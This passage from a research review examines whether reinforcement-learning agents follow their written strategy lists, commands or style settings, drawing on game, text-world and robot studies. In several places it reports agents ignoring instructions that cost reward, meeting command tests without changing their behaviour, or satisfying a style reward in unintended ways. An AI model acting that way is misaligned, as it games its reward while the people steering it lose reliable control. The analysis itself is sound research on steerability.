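DYSTIL finished 21.75 points ahead of GLAM. It was already 12.25 points ahead after cloning, and PPO then added 9.75 points to DYSTIL and almost nothing to GLAM. When the researchers kept the first list throughout training, DYSTIL's average success was 7.75 points lower, at 33%, which is only two points above cloning alone. Most of the gain from the PPO stage therefore depended on revising and testing the lists.

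It is less clear that revising the list caused the improvement. In every round, DYSTIL trains one copy with the old list and one with a new list, then keeps whichever scores better. The version with a fixed list has no second list to try. Choosing the better of two noisy candidates about 20 times could raise the score even if the new lists were no better than the old ones. A control that trained two copies with the same list but different random seeds, and kept the better one each round, would separate the effect of selection from the effect of revision.

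The averages also depend heavily on one task. The gap between DYSTIL and GLAM is 49 points in *Dynamic Obstacles* and averages about 13 across the other three tasks. In *Unlock Pickup* the results are 10% and 6%, a difference that could easily be chance if each method played 100 test episodes. The results table has no measure of variation between training runs.

Still, the improvement appears in all four tasks and at both stages of training, so having a list probably helps this agent learn. The comparison with GLAM can't show why, because the list adds both GPT-4o's knowledge of the task and several hundred words of input, and there was no control with an irrelevant list of the same length.

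### The missing edit test

In its main experiments and appendices, *DYSTIL* reports no test that changes the list while keeping the agent's weights fixed. The comparison between two copies of the agent comes closest, but PPO updates both copies before they play. If the copy with the new list does better, the cause could be the words in the list, the different training they led to, or luck.

There is reason to doubt that the trained agent would follow an edit to the list, because its reward doesn't depend on the list and the list is nearly constant. The list stays the same throughout cloning and changes at most once per round after that, so the agent can learn very little about how its behaviour should vary with it. In *Put Next*, by contrast, the goal sentence names different objects in different episodes, and the reward depends on those objects. The agent therefore has an incentive to use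 that line of its input, but no similar incentive to use the rest.

On the other hand, 10,000 steps may not be enough to remove Llama's original ability to follow instructions.

The missing experiment would take little compute. Researchers could freeze the weights of the trained *Dynamic Obstacles* agent, save a few hundred starting positions with the random numbers that move the balls, and replay each position with different lists of strategies.

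| List at test time | What a change in behaviour would mean |
|---|---|
| No list | The agent still depends on the text in some way |
| The list for *Key Corridor* | The content matters, not only the presence of a list |
| The usual list, reworded | The agent reacts to wording as well as meaning |
| The usual list plus "if a ball blocks your way, turn left" | Compare with the next row |
| The usual list plus "if a ball blocks your way, turn right" | A difference from the previous row, in the right direction, is steerability |

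The last two rows are the most informative because following either instruction should not reduce the agent's reward when both sides are free, so an agent that ignored them couldn't be doing so to protect its reward. DYSTIL already calculates a probability for each action, so the experimenter could compare the probability of "left turn" under the two lists whenever a ball is directly ahead, and run full episodes only to check for side effects such as more collisions.

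### Taking the text away

An experiment in *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the "no list" row for a different agent. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter vision-and-language model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating food or cleaning an object before putting it away. During training, the agent received files of written skills along with its observations. The system turned the text into an image to save space. The researchers then tested the agent with and without the files.

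When up to six skill files were available throughout training, removing them afterwards lowered the success rate by 12.3 points in one version and 13.3 in another. In the main version, the limit fell during training from six files to three and then to none, and the system removed files that had stopped helping. That agent scored 86.3% with the skill files and 87.9% without them.

So training with a list doesn't automatically move its contents into the weights, at least over the 180 training steps that Lu and colleagues used. They also found that the skills helped little at first, more as the agent learned to use them, and less again as the skill files were removed. Reward training therefore made the agent more dependent on the skills for a while, even though the reward didn't measure whether it followed them. This is some evidence that DYSTIL's agent still uses its list, which is never removed.

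However, an agent that has always had skill files in its input may do badly without them simply because the input looks unfamiliar. Even if the drop in performance comes from losing the content, it shows only that the agent depends on its usual advice, not that it would follow different advice.

Both this system and a later one are designed to reduce the agent's dependence on text. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent attempt the same tasks with and without skills within a single training update, and uses the difference to give extra credit for succeeding without them. When tested without skills, the agent beat the best earlier method of this type by 5.5% on ALFWorld and 4.4% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. This is useful for people who want an agent that works without a long prompt, but it could make the agent harder to control by editing its skills.

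### Rules drawn from good and bad episodes

*Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) introduces PLLB, a method that alternates between writing a rule and training a policy with the help of that rule. To write the rule, a language model receives some of the agent's highest-reward and lowest-reward episodes and describes the strategy that distinguishes them. The low-reward episodes show which habits successes and failures share. Without them, the model sometimes wrote irrelevant rules, such as one to include a bird's actions in a description when the reward depended only on the bird's colour, species or background.

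The rule's role depends on the task. In *SaySelect*, a speaker can see which two of five balls are blue and sends numbers to a listener, who has to pick those balls. Any consistent code would work, but people prefer the obvious one, where "2" means ball 2. Both players learn by Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q(s, a) values. An ordinary update assumes that the agent's next action will be the one with the highest value. PLLB's update for the listener assumes the action that maximises

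Q(s, a) + λ log π_L(a | s)

where π_L is the action distribution that a language model produces when it reads the rule, and λ sets the rule's influence, 0.25 in this game.

Suppose the speaker sends "2", and the listener's table has 0.60 for ball 3 and 0.55 for ball 2. Under the rule "choose the same number as the speaker", the language model gives probability 0.8 to ball 2 and 0.2 to ball 3. Combining these probabilities with the table values gives scores of 0.49 for ball 2 and 0.20 for ball 3, so the listener chooses ball 2 instead of ball 3. If the table had 1.00 for ball 3, that ball's score would be 0.60 and the listener would still choose it. The rule therefore determines the choice when the table values are close, but strong evidence from rewards can override it.

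As a control, Srivastava and colleagues swapped the labels on the good and bad episodes, which led the language model to write misleading rules.

| *SaySelect*, average of five runs | Real rules | Misleading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reward after 500 episodes | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Reward after 6,000 episodes | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Match with the human code after 6,000 episodes | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The comparison between DYSTIL and GLAM lacks this control. Here both groups had a rule, so the difference must come from the content of the rules. In another test, the speaker used a fixed, arbitrary code. PLLB learned the code faster than a listener with a fixed instruction to pick the same number as its partner. The method can therefore describe strange strategies as well as natural ones.

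The second task is a maze with coloured cells. The best move is south from a red cell, and north then east from a blue one. All of the final rules included the meaning of red, and 60% included the meaning of blue. The rules didn't speed up learning in the first maze, but they helped the agent learn a new maze with the same colour code faster than ordinary Q-learning. That comparison is a little unfair, because the ordinary agent couldn't see colours. A different baseline that could see them improved faster at first in the new maze but took longer to finish learning. The final rules were still far from complete, because the language model alone, using them without a Q-table, never solved the maze within the time limit.

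In both of these tasks, the finished policy takes the action with the highest value in its table. The rule shaped that table during training but isn't an input to the policy, so editing the rule afterwards would change nothing until training resumed. This is the clearest example of text that affects what an agent learns but gives no direct control over the agent later.

In a similar task, a robot has to lift a heavy paper bag that tears if it pulls on the handles. The robot learns where to grip from rewards, guided by a rule, while a separate component trained on 50 demonstrations plans the movement. A vision-and-language model with no experience of the task suggests gripping the handles. Rules based on good and bad grips shifted towards gripping less obvious places, such as the middle of the bag, and the robot learned faster with these rules than without.

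In the two picture tasks, by contrast, the rule stays in the prompt. A speaker model describes an image and a listener model tries to recreate it. For photographs of birds, the researchers used separate rewards for matching the bird's colour, its species and the background, and each reward led to its own rules. Real rules raised the colour score from 1.69 to 2.93, while misleading rules lowered it to 1.43. The other two rewards showed the same pattern. The speaker's weights never changed, so the rule alone changed its descriptions. The researchers scored each rule only on the reward it came from, so the results don't show whether the colour rule, for example, also affected the background score.

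Srivastava and colleagues also gave the results to people, in three studies:

- Fifty university students solved a maze after receiving a written rule from a similar maze, a picture of the best moves in that maze, or no help. The group with the rule needed the fewest steps and found its aid more useful than the picture group did.
- Twenty online workers rebuilt simple images from descriptions. They were faster and more accurate when the speaker had followed a PLLB rule, and 55% preferred those descriptions.
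- Twelve online workers wrote descriptions of bird photographs, half of them with a rule. The rules led to significantly better reconstructions for colour and species, but not for background.

These studies are good evidence that the rules contain information a reader can use. But people read instructions anyway, so the studies don't show whether a trained agent reads them.

### Changing the text while the weights stay fixed

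If an agent's weights never change, any difference in its results with two lists must come from the lists or from chance. *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) used this design with two 7-billion-parameter language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on TextWorldExpress, a set of eight types of text game. The games include sorting objects, collecting a coin and following a map.

Each comparison between methods used a pair of episodes with the same game and seed, and the models always chose their most likely output. This removes most of the randomness that makes edit tests noisy. With a library of eight human-written rules of 15 to 38 words each, success rose from 15.63% to 20.63%, and the agents needed 2.64 fewer turns on average. The 95% interval for the gain in success is 1.88 to 9.38 points.

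This "add" edit test shows that adding text changed how well these agents played, but it doesn't measure whether they followed the text. The gain was 15 points in the coin game, 10 in sorting and zero in three of the eight types. Where there was no gain, the agent may have ignored the rules, followed them without benefit, or lacked the skill to carry them out.

The models' own rules were much less successful. Ray and Goyal had each model read three of its own training games of each type and write one rule. When the models read only the last 12 actions and the outcome, their rules lowered success from 16.88% without a rule to 11.25%. When they read a detailed record of every step, success was 15%. Ray and Goyal then examined 32 of these rules by hand.

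| Type of rule | Number |
|---|---|
| Specific, correct and possible to carry out | 7 |
| Plausible but too vague to affect a decision | 9 |
| Copied from a detail of one game | 5 |
| Wrong about the goal or about what causes what | 9 |
| Badly formed | 2 |

One person sorted the rules, knowing which method had produced each one, so the counts are only a rough guide. But the general pattern, that most of these lists weren't worth following, would explain a lot.

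Larger models do better. *TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five fixed models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, on six benchmarks that range from spreadsheets to ALFWorld. The agent attempts each training task four times with the same text in its prompt. If some attempts succeed and others fail, a second model looks for the point where they diverged and proposes an edit to the text. If all four have the same result, it looks for a pattern shared with other tasks. It then checks the proposed edits against evidence from the whole batch and applies at most four of them. The new text replaces the old only if it scores higher on separate validation tasks.

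This method uses reward to select the text and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. Average success rose by 24.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 15.3 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen still gained 14.1 points when it wrote its own edits, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger model writing the rules. The failure that Ray and Goyal found therefore probably came from using 7-billion-parameter models and small amounts of training data, not from written rules in general.

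The results on ALFWorld also show that a fixed agent can respond strongly to its text. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 50.8% of tasks with no added text, 47.8% with advice written by a person, 59.7% with advice that a language model wrote in one go, and 84.3% with the text from Huai and colleagues. The mere presence of advice is unlikely to explain these results, because success rates differed widely among the three kinds of advice.

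That explanation does seem to hold for some other agents. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed agents that store lessons from past attempts. The researchers emptied the lessons, scrambled them, swapped them for irrelevant ones, or replaced them with meaningless symbols. In one system that navigates websites, removing the lessons altogether lowered success, but scrambling them or replacing them with symbols made little difference. The agents reacted much more when the researchers damaged complete records of past attempts.

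Zhao and colleagues blame this partly on vague lessons, which fits the hand-sorted rules above. Many of the texts from *TextualRL* are more specific. One is that an agent in ALFWorld should check its inventory immediately when an attempt to take or move something has no effect. DYSTIL's lists contain both vague and specific advice, so testing a meaningless list of the same length would be a valuable addition to its experiments.

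### The effect of a single rule

A gain from a whole list doesn't show which items produced it. Huai and colleagues state that their validation step scores the complete text, not the individual edits. For one update on each of three benchmarks, they compared the text before the update, with the proposed edits, and with the edits after review. Review added 0.64 points on SearchQA, 1.16 on OfficeQA and 1.07 on DocVQA, which, given the sizes of the test sets, amounts to nine, two and four extra correct answers. Scores rose on all three benchmarks, but two more correct answers out of 172 on OfficeQA is very weak evidence that better wording caused the improvement.

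Ray and Goyal came closer to testing rules one at a time. In a separate experiment, they restarted failed games from the same moment, tried two different actions, and had the model write a rule from any difference in the results. This produced seven valid rules, three of which passed a check on a few development games. They then tested each of the seven on 20 new games.

One accepted rule, for Mistral in the coin game, cut success from five games in 20 to one in 20. A rejected rule for arithmetic raised it from one to two. The other five rules did not change success, but two of them raised the partial reward, so the agent's behaviour must have changed.

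Even the evidence that the coin rule does harm is limited. At least four of the 20 games must have changed from a win to a loss. If exactly four changed, a two-sided sign test gives a 0.125 probability of so lopsided a result by chance, and the evidence is weaker if other games changed in both directions. Because the models always choose their most likely output, we can be fairly confident that the rule changed the result in those games, but it would take more than 20 games to establish whether it does harm in coin games generally.

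Overlapping rules create another difficulty, because deleting them one at a time can make useful rules look useless. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of episodes with no list and in 60% with rule A, rule B or both. Deleting either rule from the full list has no effect, but adding either one to an empty list raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. The two items about needless turning in DYSTIL's best list could easily overlap in this way. An experimenter should therefore test each rule both by removing it from the full list and by adding it to an empty one.

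## Game agents told how to play

The strategies in DYSTIL's list are advice for completing a task, so following them is meant to increase reward. In games, people also give instructions that make winning harder. A player might want a teammate who retreats on command, or a character who fights only with a spear. Training therefore has to encourage the agent to follow instructions as well as to win.

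### Winning a strategy game under human commands

*Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2022) used recordings of people for this purpose. Its game, MiniRTS, is a small real-time strategy game in which the player gathers resources, builds an army, and wins by killing the enemy's units or destroying its base. The seven types of unit beat each other in a rock-paper-scissors pattern.

An existing dataset contains games played by pairs of people. One person typed commands such as "attack", "retreat" or "build an archer", and the other controlled the units. The dataset has 63,285 commands, but the players won only 47.2% of their games, even though their opponents were weaker than the standard one.

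The agent receives the typed text directly. A recurrent network converts each command into a vector, which the policy uses along with the agent's observation. A special input means "no command".

It is hard to write a reward for obeying "attack", because so many sequences of moves count as attacking. Xu and colleagues instead measured obedience by how well the policy predicts what the human player did after each command. Training maximises the expected return with no command, subject to

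E[−log π(a | o, c)] ≤ δ

where *o* is the observation, *c* the command, *a* the person's action, and E the average over the recordings. If the policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.5, that action contributes 0.69 to the average. At a probability of 0.1, it contributes 2.3. The limit δ leaves some room for disagreement, so the agent can attack a nearly dead enemy where the person attacked a healthy one.

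Commands are left out of the reinforcement learning because an agent trained on random commands learns to ignore them, as they usually make winning harder. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with agents that received either random commands or commands from a model of the human commanders during reinforcement learning. These agents later won about as often with random commands as with none.

Their algorithm, RED (short for "reinforced demonstration distillation"), works as follows:

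1. Train the policy by behavioural cloning on the human recordings. Reinforcement learning from scratch failed completely.
2. Run PPO with no commands and a reward for winning.
3. Return to behavioural cloning, on equal amounts of human recordings and the agent's own winning games.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Using more of the agent's own games makes the agent worse at predicting the human players, so the balance in step 3 enforces the constraint. Xu and colleagues kept the prediction error within 10% of the error from cloning alone.

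In principle, RED's network could learn one policy for "no command" and an unrelated one for commands, so that practice at winning without commands never improved its play under them. Switch, an agent built this way from two separate networks, won 12.3% of games with random commands, while RED won 29.8%. Some of the skill RED learned without commands therefore probably carried over to its play under commands.

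### Measuring obedience by wins and losses

The main test changed the commands and counted wins. "RL only" is an agent that went through steps 1 and 2 but never returned to the recordings.

| Win rate (%) by type of command | RL only | Switch | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the best unit against this enemy | 89.3 | 78.7 | 92.6 |
| No command | 57.5 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| Random | 53.3 | 12.3 | 29.8 |
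| From a model of human commanders | 43.6 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Build the worst unit against this enemy | 15.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With the same weights, RED's win rate ranged from 92.6% to 0.9% depending on the text it received. Obeying the worst commands lowered its win rate by 57 percentage points compared with receiving no commands.

An agent losing when given bad commands is only weak evidence that it follows them, because an agent that was merely confused by the text would lose too. Its improvement when given good commands is stronger evidence, because the best unit to build depends on the enemy's army.

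Xu and colleagues describe the RL-only agent as ignoring commands, but their results don't fully support this. Its win rate ranged from 15.9% with the worst building command to 89.3% with the best, and it built the requested unit within 30 steps in 82% to 99% of tests. It hardly reacted to random commands, so it may have kept following commands about what to build while becoming less responsive to commands about how to fight. Either way, the agent retained some of what it had learned about commands after reward training that didn't involve them.

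Deleting half the words in the best commands lowered RED's win rate from 92.6% to 61.1%, and replacing half with random words lowered it to 56.7%. Shuffling the words lowered it to 77.9%. A person would still understand "archer an build", so RED is partly sensitive to wording rather than meaning.

Thirty student volunteers then played with four of the agents and ranked them by obedience. The average ranks were 2.3 for RED, 2.4 for Switch, 2.5 for an agent trained on both objectives at once, and 2.8 for the RL-only agent. Random ranking would give each agent an average of 2.5, so the volunteers saw little difference. They won more games with RED than with Switch, and about as many with RED as with the RL-only agent.

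### Commands that succeed without changing anything

*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human recordings with rules that check the state of the game. The commands are fixed symbols, not text. At any time, the agent has one command each for its economy, the makeup of its army, its military posture and its workers. The 16 commands give 192 combinations.

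Each command has its own test. "Heavy", for example, succeeds if the agent produces at least three new military units and at least 75% of them are of the heavy type. Training maximises the game reward while trying to keep every command's success rate at 80% or above. Each command has a weight λ that determines how much its own reward counts, and λ changes after each round of training:

new λ = old λ + 0.01 × (0.8 − success rate)

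At a success rate of 0.6, λ rises by 0.002 per round, so the agent gradually gains more from obeying that command. When the success rate is above 0.8, λ falls again.

By the end of training, all 16 success rates were between 0.75 and 1.00. Leenders and colleagues then changed one command in the middle of a game and compared the result with a game that had the same random seed and a standard set of commands.

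| New command | What they measured | Standard commands | New command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| Heavy | Heavy share of new army | 0% | 100% |
| Ranged | Ranged share of new army | 0% | 100% |
| Offense | Army's position, from own base (0) to enemy base (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| Harass | Share of workers in enemy half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

In paired games, "Offense" and "Harass" had essentially no effect on the agent's behaviour, although both had succeeded 79% of the time in training. The agent usually received "Offense" when it already had an army and would have advanced anyway. Leenders and colleagues recommend calculating the success rate from paired games, so that it counts only behaviour that the command changes.

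The same problem affects the unit-building test in MiniRTS. One of the agents that Xu and colleagues classify as ignoring commands built spearmen in 82.6% of the tests where it was told to, but built archers in only 2.3% of the tests where it was told to build those. It probably built spearmen whatever the command was.

The perfect scores for "Heavy" and "Ranged" also need careful interpretation, because the network chooses military units with a separate component that receives only the command. This component has a built-in bias towards the requested type, and the researchers trained it directly on the correct answer. "Grow" had no such help, so its result is better evidence that rewarding obedience can work.

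How much obeying a command hurt the agent's results depended on the opponent. From the same position against a program called coacAI, the agent won all eight games with "Light" and lost all eight with "Heavy". With "Ranged", it also won all eight games against coacAI, but it won only one of eight against another program, ObiBotKenobi, which it had beaten in seven out of seven games with the standard commands.

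An agent can learn to take commands without becoming weaker. When a second program chose sensible commands, the agent trained with commands beat ObiBotKenobi in 97% of decisive games, against 55% for an agent trained without them. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the agent trained without commands also lacked the other agent's component for choosing units.

### Football tactics as numbers

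Football instructions such as "defend deep and counterattack quickly" have no obvious success test. In *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) avoid needing one by translating each instruction into numbers, which the policy receives instead of the sentence. Their system, Language-Controlled Diverse Style Policies, comes from the games company Tencent and plays five-a-side matches in a simulator called Google Research Football.

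The style parameters cover ten behaviours, including scoring, passing, holding the ball, the spacing between players, and how far forward the team plays. Each behaviour has one or more parameters, which are either numbers from 0 to 1 or on/off switches. Before each training match, the system draws a random set of parameters. As in *CounterPlay*, these are part of the policy's input and also change its reward. The agent trains with PPO, first against a built-in opponent and then against copies of itself.

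Ten behaviours allow a huge number of styles, and many combinations make little sense. The system therefore practises some parameter values more than others. It draws the value *v* with a probability proportional to

exp(H_max − H(v))

where H(v) is the average entropy of the agent's actions when the parameter equals *v*, and H_max is the highest such entropy for that parameter. Low entropy means the agent acts decisively. A value with an entropy of 1 comes up 2.7 times as often as one with an entropy of 2. Compared with drawing all values equally often, this raised the average return across styles from 1.81 to 3.50 and gave each parameter a wider range of effects.

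A separate network, the style interpreter, translates the sentences:

1. A small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, processes the instruction, and an added layer turns the result into an initial score Y for each parameter.
2. The same model processes a fixed description of the behaviour that each parameter controls. A second small network turns this into a scale γ and a shift β.
3. The parameter is γ × Y + β. With Y = 0.5, γ = 1.2 and β = 0.1, for example, it would be 0.7.

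Language models produced most of the interpreter's training data. GPT-4 wrote 8,600 instructions for six tactics, DeepSeek-R1 chose the parameters for each, and GPT-4 checked them. Human experts reviewed a random 10%, plus the cases GPT-4 had sent back.

On instructions not used in training, the interpreter's mean error was 0.671, compared with 0.751 for the best of three earlier methods. Always answering 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 would never be wrong by more than 0.5, so these figures can't be average errors per parameter on that scale. They are useful for ranking interpreters but don't show how accurate they are.

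To test the whole system, Sun and colleagues used 30 instructions for each tactic and played ten matches with each. The tactics differed in the expected directions. "All-out Attack" produced more goals and shots than "Balanced Play" but also conceded more. "Park the Bus", which is extremely defensive, led to compact teams and many draws, and "Tiki-Taka", which relies on short passes, had the most passes and possession. The pattern was similar when larger language models, such as GPT-4o, chose the parameters. But none of the tactics had a numerical target, so the steering error is unknown.

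Testing one parameter at a time gives clearer results. Sun and colleagues set one parameter to 0 or 1, kept the others at standard values, and played 1,000 matches at each setting.

| Parameter (0 → 1) | Goals scored | Goals conceded | Passes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 1.39 → 3.55 | 2.52 → 1.28 | 137 → 123 | 34% → 59% |
| Avoiding goals against | 1.87 → 2.72 | 10.91 → 1.02 | 132 → 125 | 22% → 54% |
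| Passing | 2.56 → 2.39 | 1.49 → 1.41 | 131 → 150 | 50% → 47% |
| Spacing | 2.48 → 2.62 | 1.49 → 3.89 | 163 → 118 | 50% → 33% |
| Forward formation | 1.26 → 2.90 | 1.14 → 8.51 | 115 → 116 | 28% → 31% |

The parameters work, but they have large side effects. Moving the players closer together produced more passes than asking for more passes did, presumably because short passes are easier. Teams won about half their matches under most settings, but an extreme formation in either direction lowered their win rate by around 20 percentage points. Some of these effects come from football itself, since even a perfectly obedient team would be open to counterattacks if it pushed everyone forward.

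The held-out instructions were new sentences about the same six tactics. Sun and colleagues did not hold out a tactic or test a mixture, such as Tiki-Taka passing with a Park-the-Bus defence. The interpreter seems more likely than the policy to fail such a test, because it was trained on only six tactics, while the policy has practised many random mixtures of parameters.

### Coachable agents

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, applied a similar method to commercial video games at Sony. Here too the requests are numbers, and there is no interpreter for text. Each style *i* has its own reward rᵢ and a weight θᵢ, and the total reward is

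r(s, a, θ) = r_task(s, a) + θ₁r₁(s, a) + … + θ_N r_N(s, a)

The policy and the value function both receive the weights θ as input. The value function, which estimates the expected return, changes from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a, θ), so laying a trap can have a high value when the user wants traps and a low one when the user wants spear attacks. A negative weight discourages a style. The task reward is always present, so the agent is also rewarded for winning.

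Most of the experiments use *Horizon Forbidden West*, in which the heroine uses a spear, traps and six other weapons to fight animal-like machines. The agent has 18 style weights. In 87% of training episodes only one was active, in 10% all 18 had random values, and in 3% all were zero. Results got worse when every episode used random values for all 18, probably because many styles conflict.

The researchers also augment their data by relabelling each recorded step with four new requests. Suppose the request was for traps but the agent hits a machine with its spear, and that the task reward is 1 and the spear reward is 5. Under the original request, the step earns 1. If the system relabels the request as "spear" with a weight of 0.8, the same step earns 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. The agent can then learn about spear fighting from an episode where the request was for traps. Without relabelling, both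 the win rate and the match with the requested style fell sharply.

Training episodes in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* start with different amounts of tyre wear and fuel, because an agent can't learn to look after its tyres if it never drives on worn ones. In *Horizon*, episodes differ in the enemy, the location and the starting positions.

Capobianco and colleagues tested the *Horizon* agent in 57,000 fights against 19 types of machine. The style score is the share of damage that fits the request or, for requests to remove parts, the share of those parts the agent removed.

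| Request | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| Skykiller (an explosive weapon) | 1.00 | 99% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 92% |
| Icestorm Boltblaster (another weapon) | 1.00 | 88% |
| Spear | 0.90 | 83% |
| Damage while the enemy is frozen | 0.85 | 99% |
| Damage while the enemy is stunned by shock | 0.41 | 99% |
| Remove canisters | 0.37 | 96% |

Fighting with a spear lowered the coachable agent's win rate by 17 percentage points. The researchers trained a specialist that fought only with the spear to test whether the drop came from the style itself or from learning so many styles in one network. The specialist won 86% of its fights with a style score of 0.92, so most of the drop comes from the spear. The shock specialist reached a style score of 0.56 but won only 71%. The coachable agent's 0.41 for shock is therefore not the highest score possible, but a higher score may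 mean losing more fights.

Users can adjust this balance after training by changing the weight. In *Gran Turismo*, saving tyres or fuel delayed the next pit stop by up to 60% and added two to three seconds to each lap. Another setting controls how closely the car approaches its rivals. Smaller distances led to more wins but more collisions.

The agent follows the style reward, which may differ from what the user intended. When asked to remove parts from a machine, it removed about twice as many as it did under other requests, often by blowing off several at once with explosives. The reward did not distinguish between detaching a part and destroying it.

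The agent followed requests that changed during a fight, which is strong evidence of steerability. In training, the request had stayed the same for a whole fight. In tests, the researchers changed the requested weapon when the enemy had lost half its health. The agent selected the new weapon after an average of 3.5 steps, or about 0.7 seconds, and still won nearly every fight.

In the third task, a simulated humanoid had to walk with one of three arm poses and a chosen step length. The agent met each request about 95% of the time. Without style inputs and rewards, it never held the right pose, and its steps were the right length about 5% of the time. Training drew the pose and step length independently, so these results show control over combinations but not generalisation to new ones.

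### Two styles at once

Capobianco and colleagues tested new combinations in *Horizon* by requesting a weapon, or traps, together with an elemental effect such as fire or acid. The training episodes with 18 random weights contained such pairs, but almost always mixed with other requests. The requested weapon ranked first for damage in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, the requested element in 12, and both in 11.

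These results look less impressive beside those for single requests. In nine of the 16 pairs, one of the two requests alone put both the right weapon and element first. For example, an agent asked only for the Corrosive Blastsling does most of its elemental damage with acid, so it would pass "Corrosive Blastsling and acid" even if it ignored the request for acid.

The agent passed all nine of these pairs. It passed two of the seven pairs that required it to use both requests, and narrowly missed two more. One success was the Corrosive Blastsling with adhesive, which slows enemies. Damage to slowed enemies rose from 22 points with the weapon request alone to 1,022 with both. Even when the agent failed, the second request usually had some effect. Adding purgewater to a request for traps raised purgewater damage from 200 to 764, although acid still did more damage.

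So the agent can combine styles to some extent, but 11 out of 16 overstates how reliably it does so.

### Sentences or numbers

Xu and colleagues send text straight to the policy, so nobody has to decide in advance which aspects of play matter. Their training set had 38,558 different commands. But training requires some way to tell whether the agent obeyed, and they had to rely on recordings of mediocre players.

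*Multi-Objective Instruction-Aware Representation Learning in Procedural Content Generation RL* (2025) describes an agent that builds game levels from written instructions. A frozen encoder turns each instruction into a vector for the policy. A separate function extracts the objectives and target values from the same instruction to calculate the reward, but the reward covers only a predefined set of objectives.

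Translating the text into parameters first makes errors easier to find. If a football team attacks when told to defend, a developer can check whether the parameters were set for attack, which means the interpreter mistranslated the instruction, or for defence, which means the policy failed to follow them. Developers can also replace the interpreter without retraining the policy. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same structure outside games, translating a person's comments and the robot's surroundings into weights for a navigation policy trained by reinforcement learning.

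The translation also discards anything the parameters can't represent. The football system has no parameter for "Keep the ball on the left wing", so the interpreter would have to return settings for something else. "Defend until we score, then attack" would require the interpreter to change the parameters during the match. Two sentences with different meanings but the same parameters would produce the same style of play, however good the policy was.

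None of these projects trained both designs on the same game, so there is no direct measurement of which follows instructions better. The numerical agents are good evidence that reward training can produce steerable behaviour, but they don't show that an agent would learn the same control from sentences.

Some methods use text only during training, as PLLB does in its ball game and maze. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023), a person tells the training algorithm which of several possible policies to produce, so that the agent cooperates better with people.

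People can expand a set of styles by providing more feedback. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lets people compare pairs of robot attempts and describe in their own words what makes one better. The policy receives these descriptions as text, with a score for each. People can add new descriptions as the robot improves, but the policy learns to use them through further rounds of training.

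## What robots do when the instruction is changed

Unlike the football and *Horizon* agents, which learned from rewards that changed with the request, most robot policies have learned by copying demonstrations, with no reward for following instructions. Their instructions are ordinary sentences, so researchers can test the policies by editing the text directly.

### Succeeding without the instruction

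In pilot experiments, *LangForce* trained a VLA on images alone. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 household tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, against 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. These are two models with different weights, so the comparison doesn't test how either responds to a changed instruction, but it does show that success on these tasks is almost no evidence that a robot uses its instructions.

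Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, deleted the instructions given to three vision-language-action models (VLAs) that had been trained with instructions. The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks. With instructions, every model succeeded at least 85% of the time on every set.

| Success without text (%) | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
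|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGR00T, trained without text | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, text deleted after training | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, text deleted after training | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0, text deleted after training | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

All ten tasks in the Goal set take place in the same scene. A robot that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, and three of the four models did about that well. In the other sets, each scene has one task, so the image is often enough to identify it.

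The much larger drop for π0 shows that it depends on having text, but does not show that it would follow a different instruction. The same is true of the result for the agent that lost its skill files.

### How a scene replaces the text

*LangForce* explains the problem with Bayes' rule. For an action *a*, a scene *s* and an instruction *l*,

π(a | s, l) = p(a | s) × p(l | a, s) ÷ p(l | s)

Here p(a | s) is how often the demonstrators took that action in that scene, whatever the instruction. The rest of the formula adjusts this frequency to fit the instruction.

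Suppose a scene contains a bowl, a drawer and a stove. The instruction is to put the bowl in the drawer in half the recordings and on the stove in the other half. Given only the scene, the probability of carrying the bowl towards the drawer is 0.5. The formula changes this probability to 0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 1 under the drawer instruction and 0.5 × 0 ÷ 0.5 = 0 under the stove instruction, so in this example the instruction fully determines where the bowl goes.

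If every recording of the scene has the drawer instruction, p(l | a, s) and p(l | s) are both 1 for every action in the recordings, so they cancel and only the habit is left. This is the visual shortcut, in which the policy chooses actions from the image and ignores the text. According to *APT*, training tends to find this shortcut partly because a policy that depends only on the image is simpler. A network whose movement component starts from random weights is therefore likely to settle on it when the text would reduce its error only slightly.

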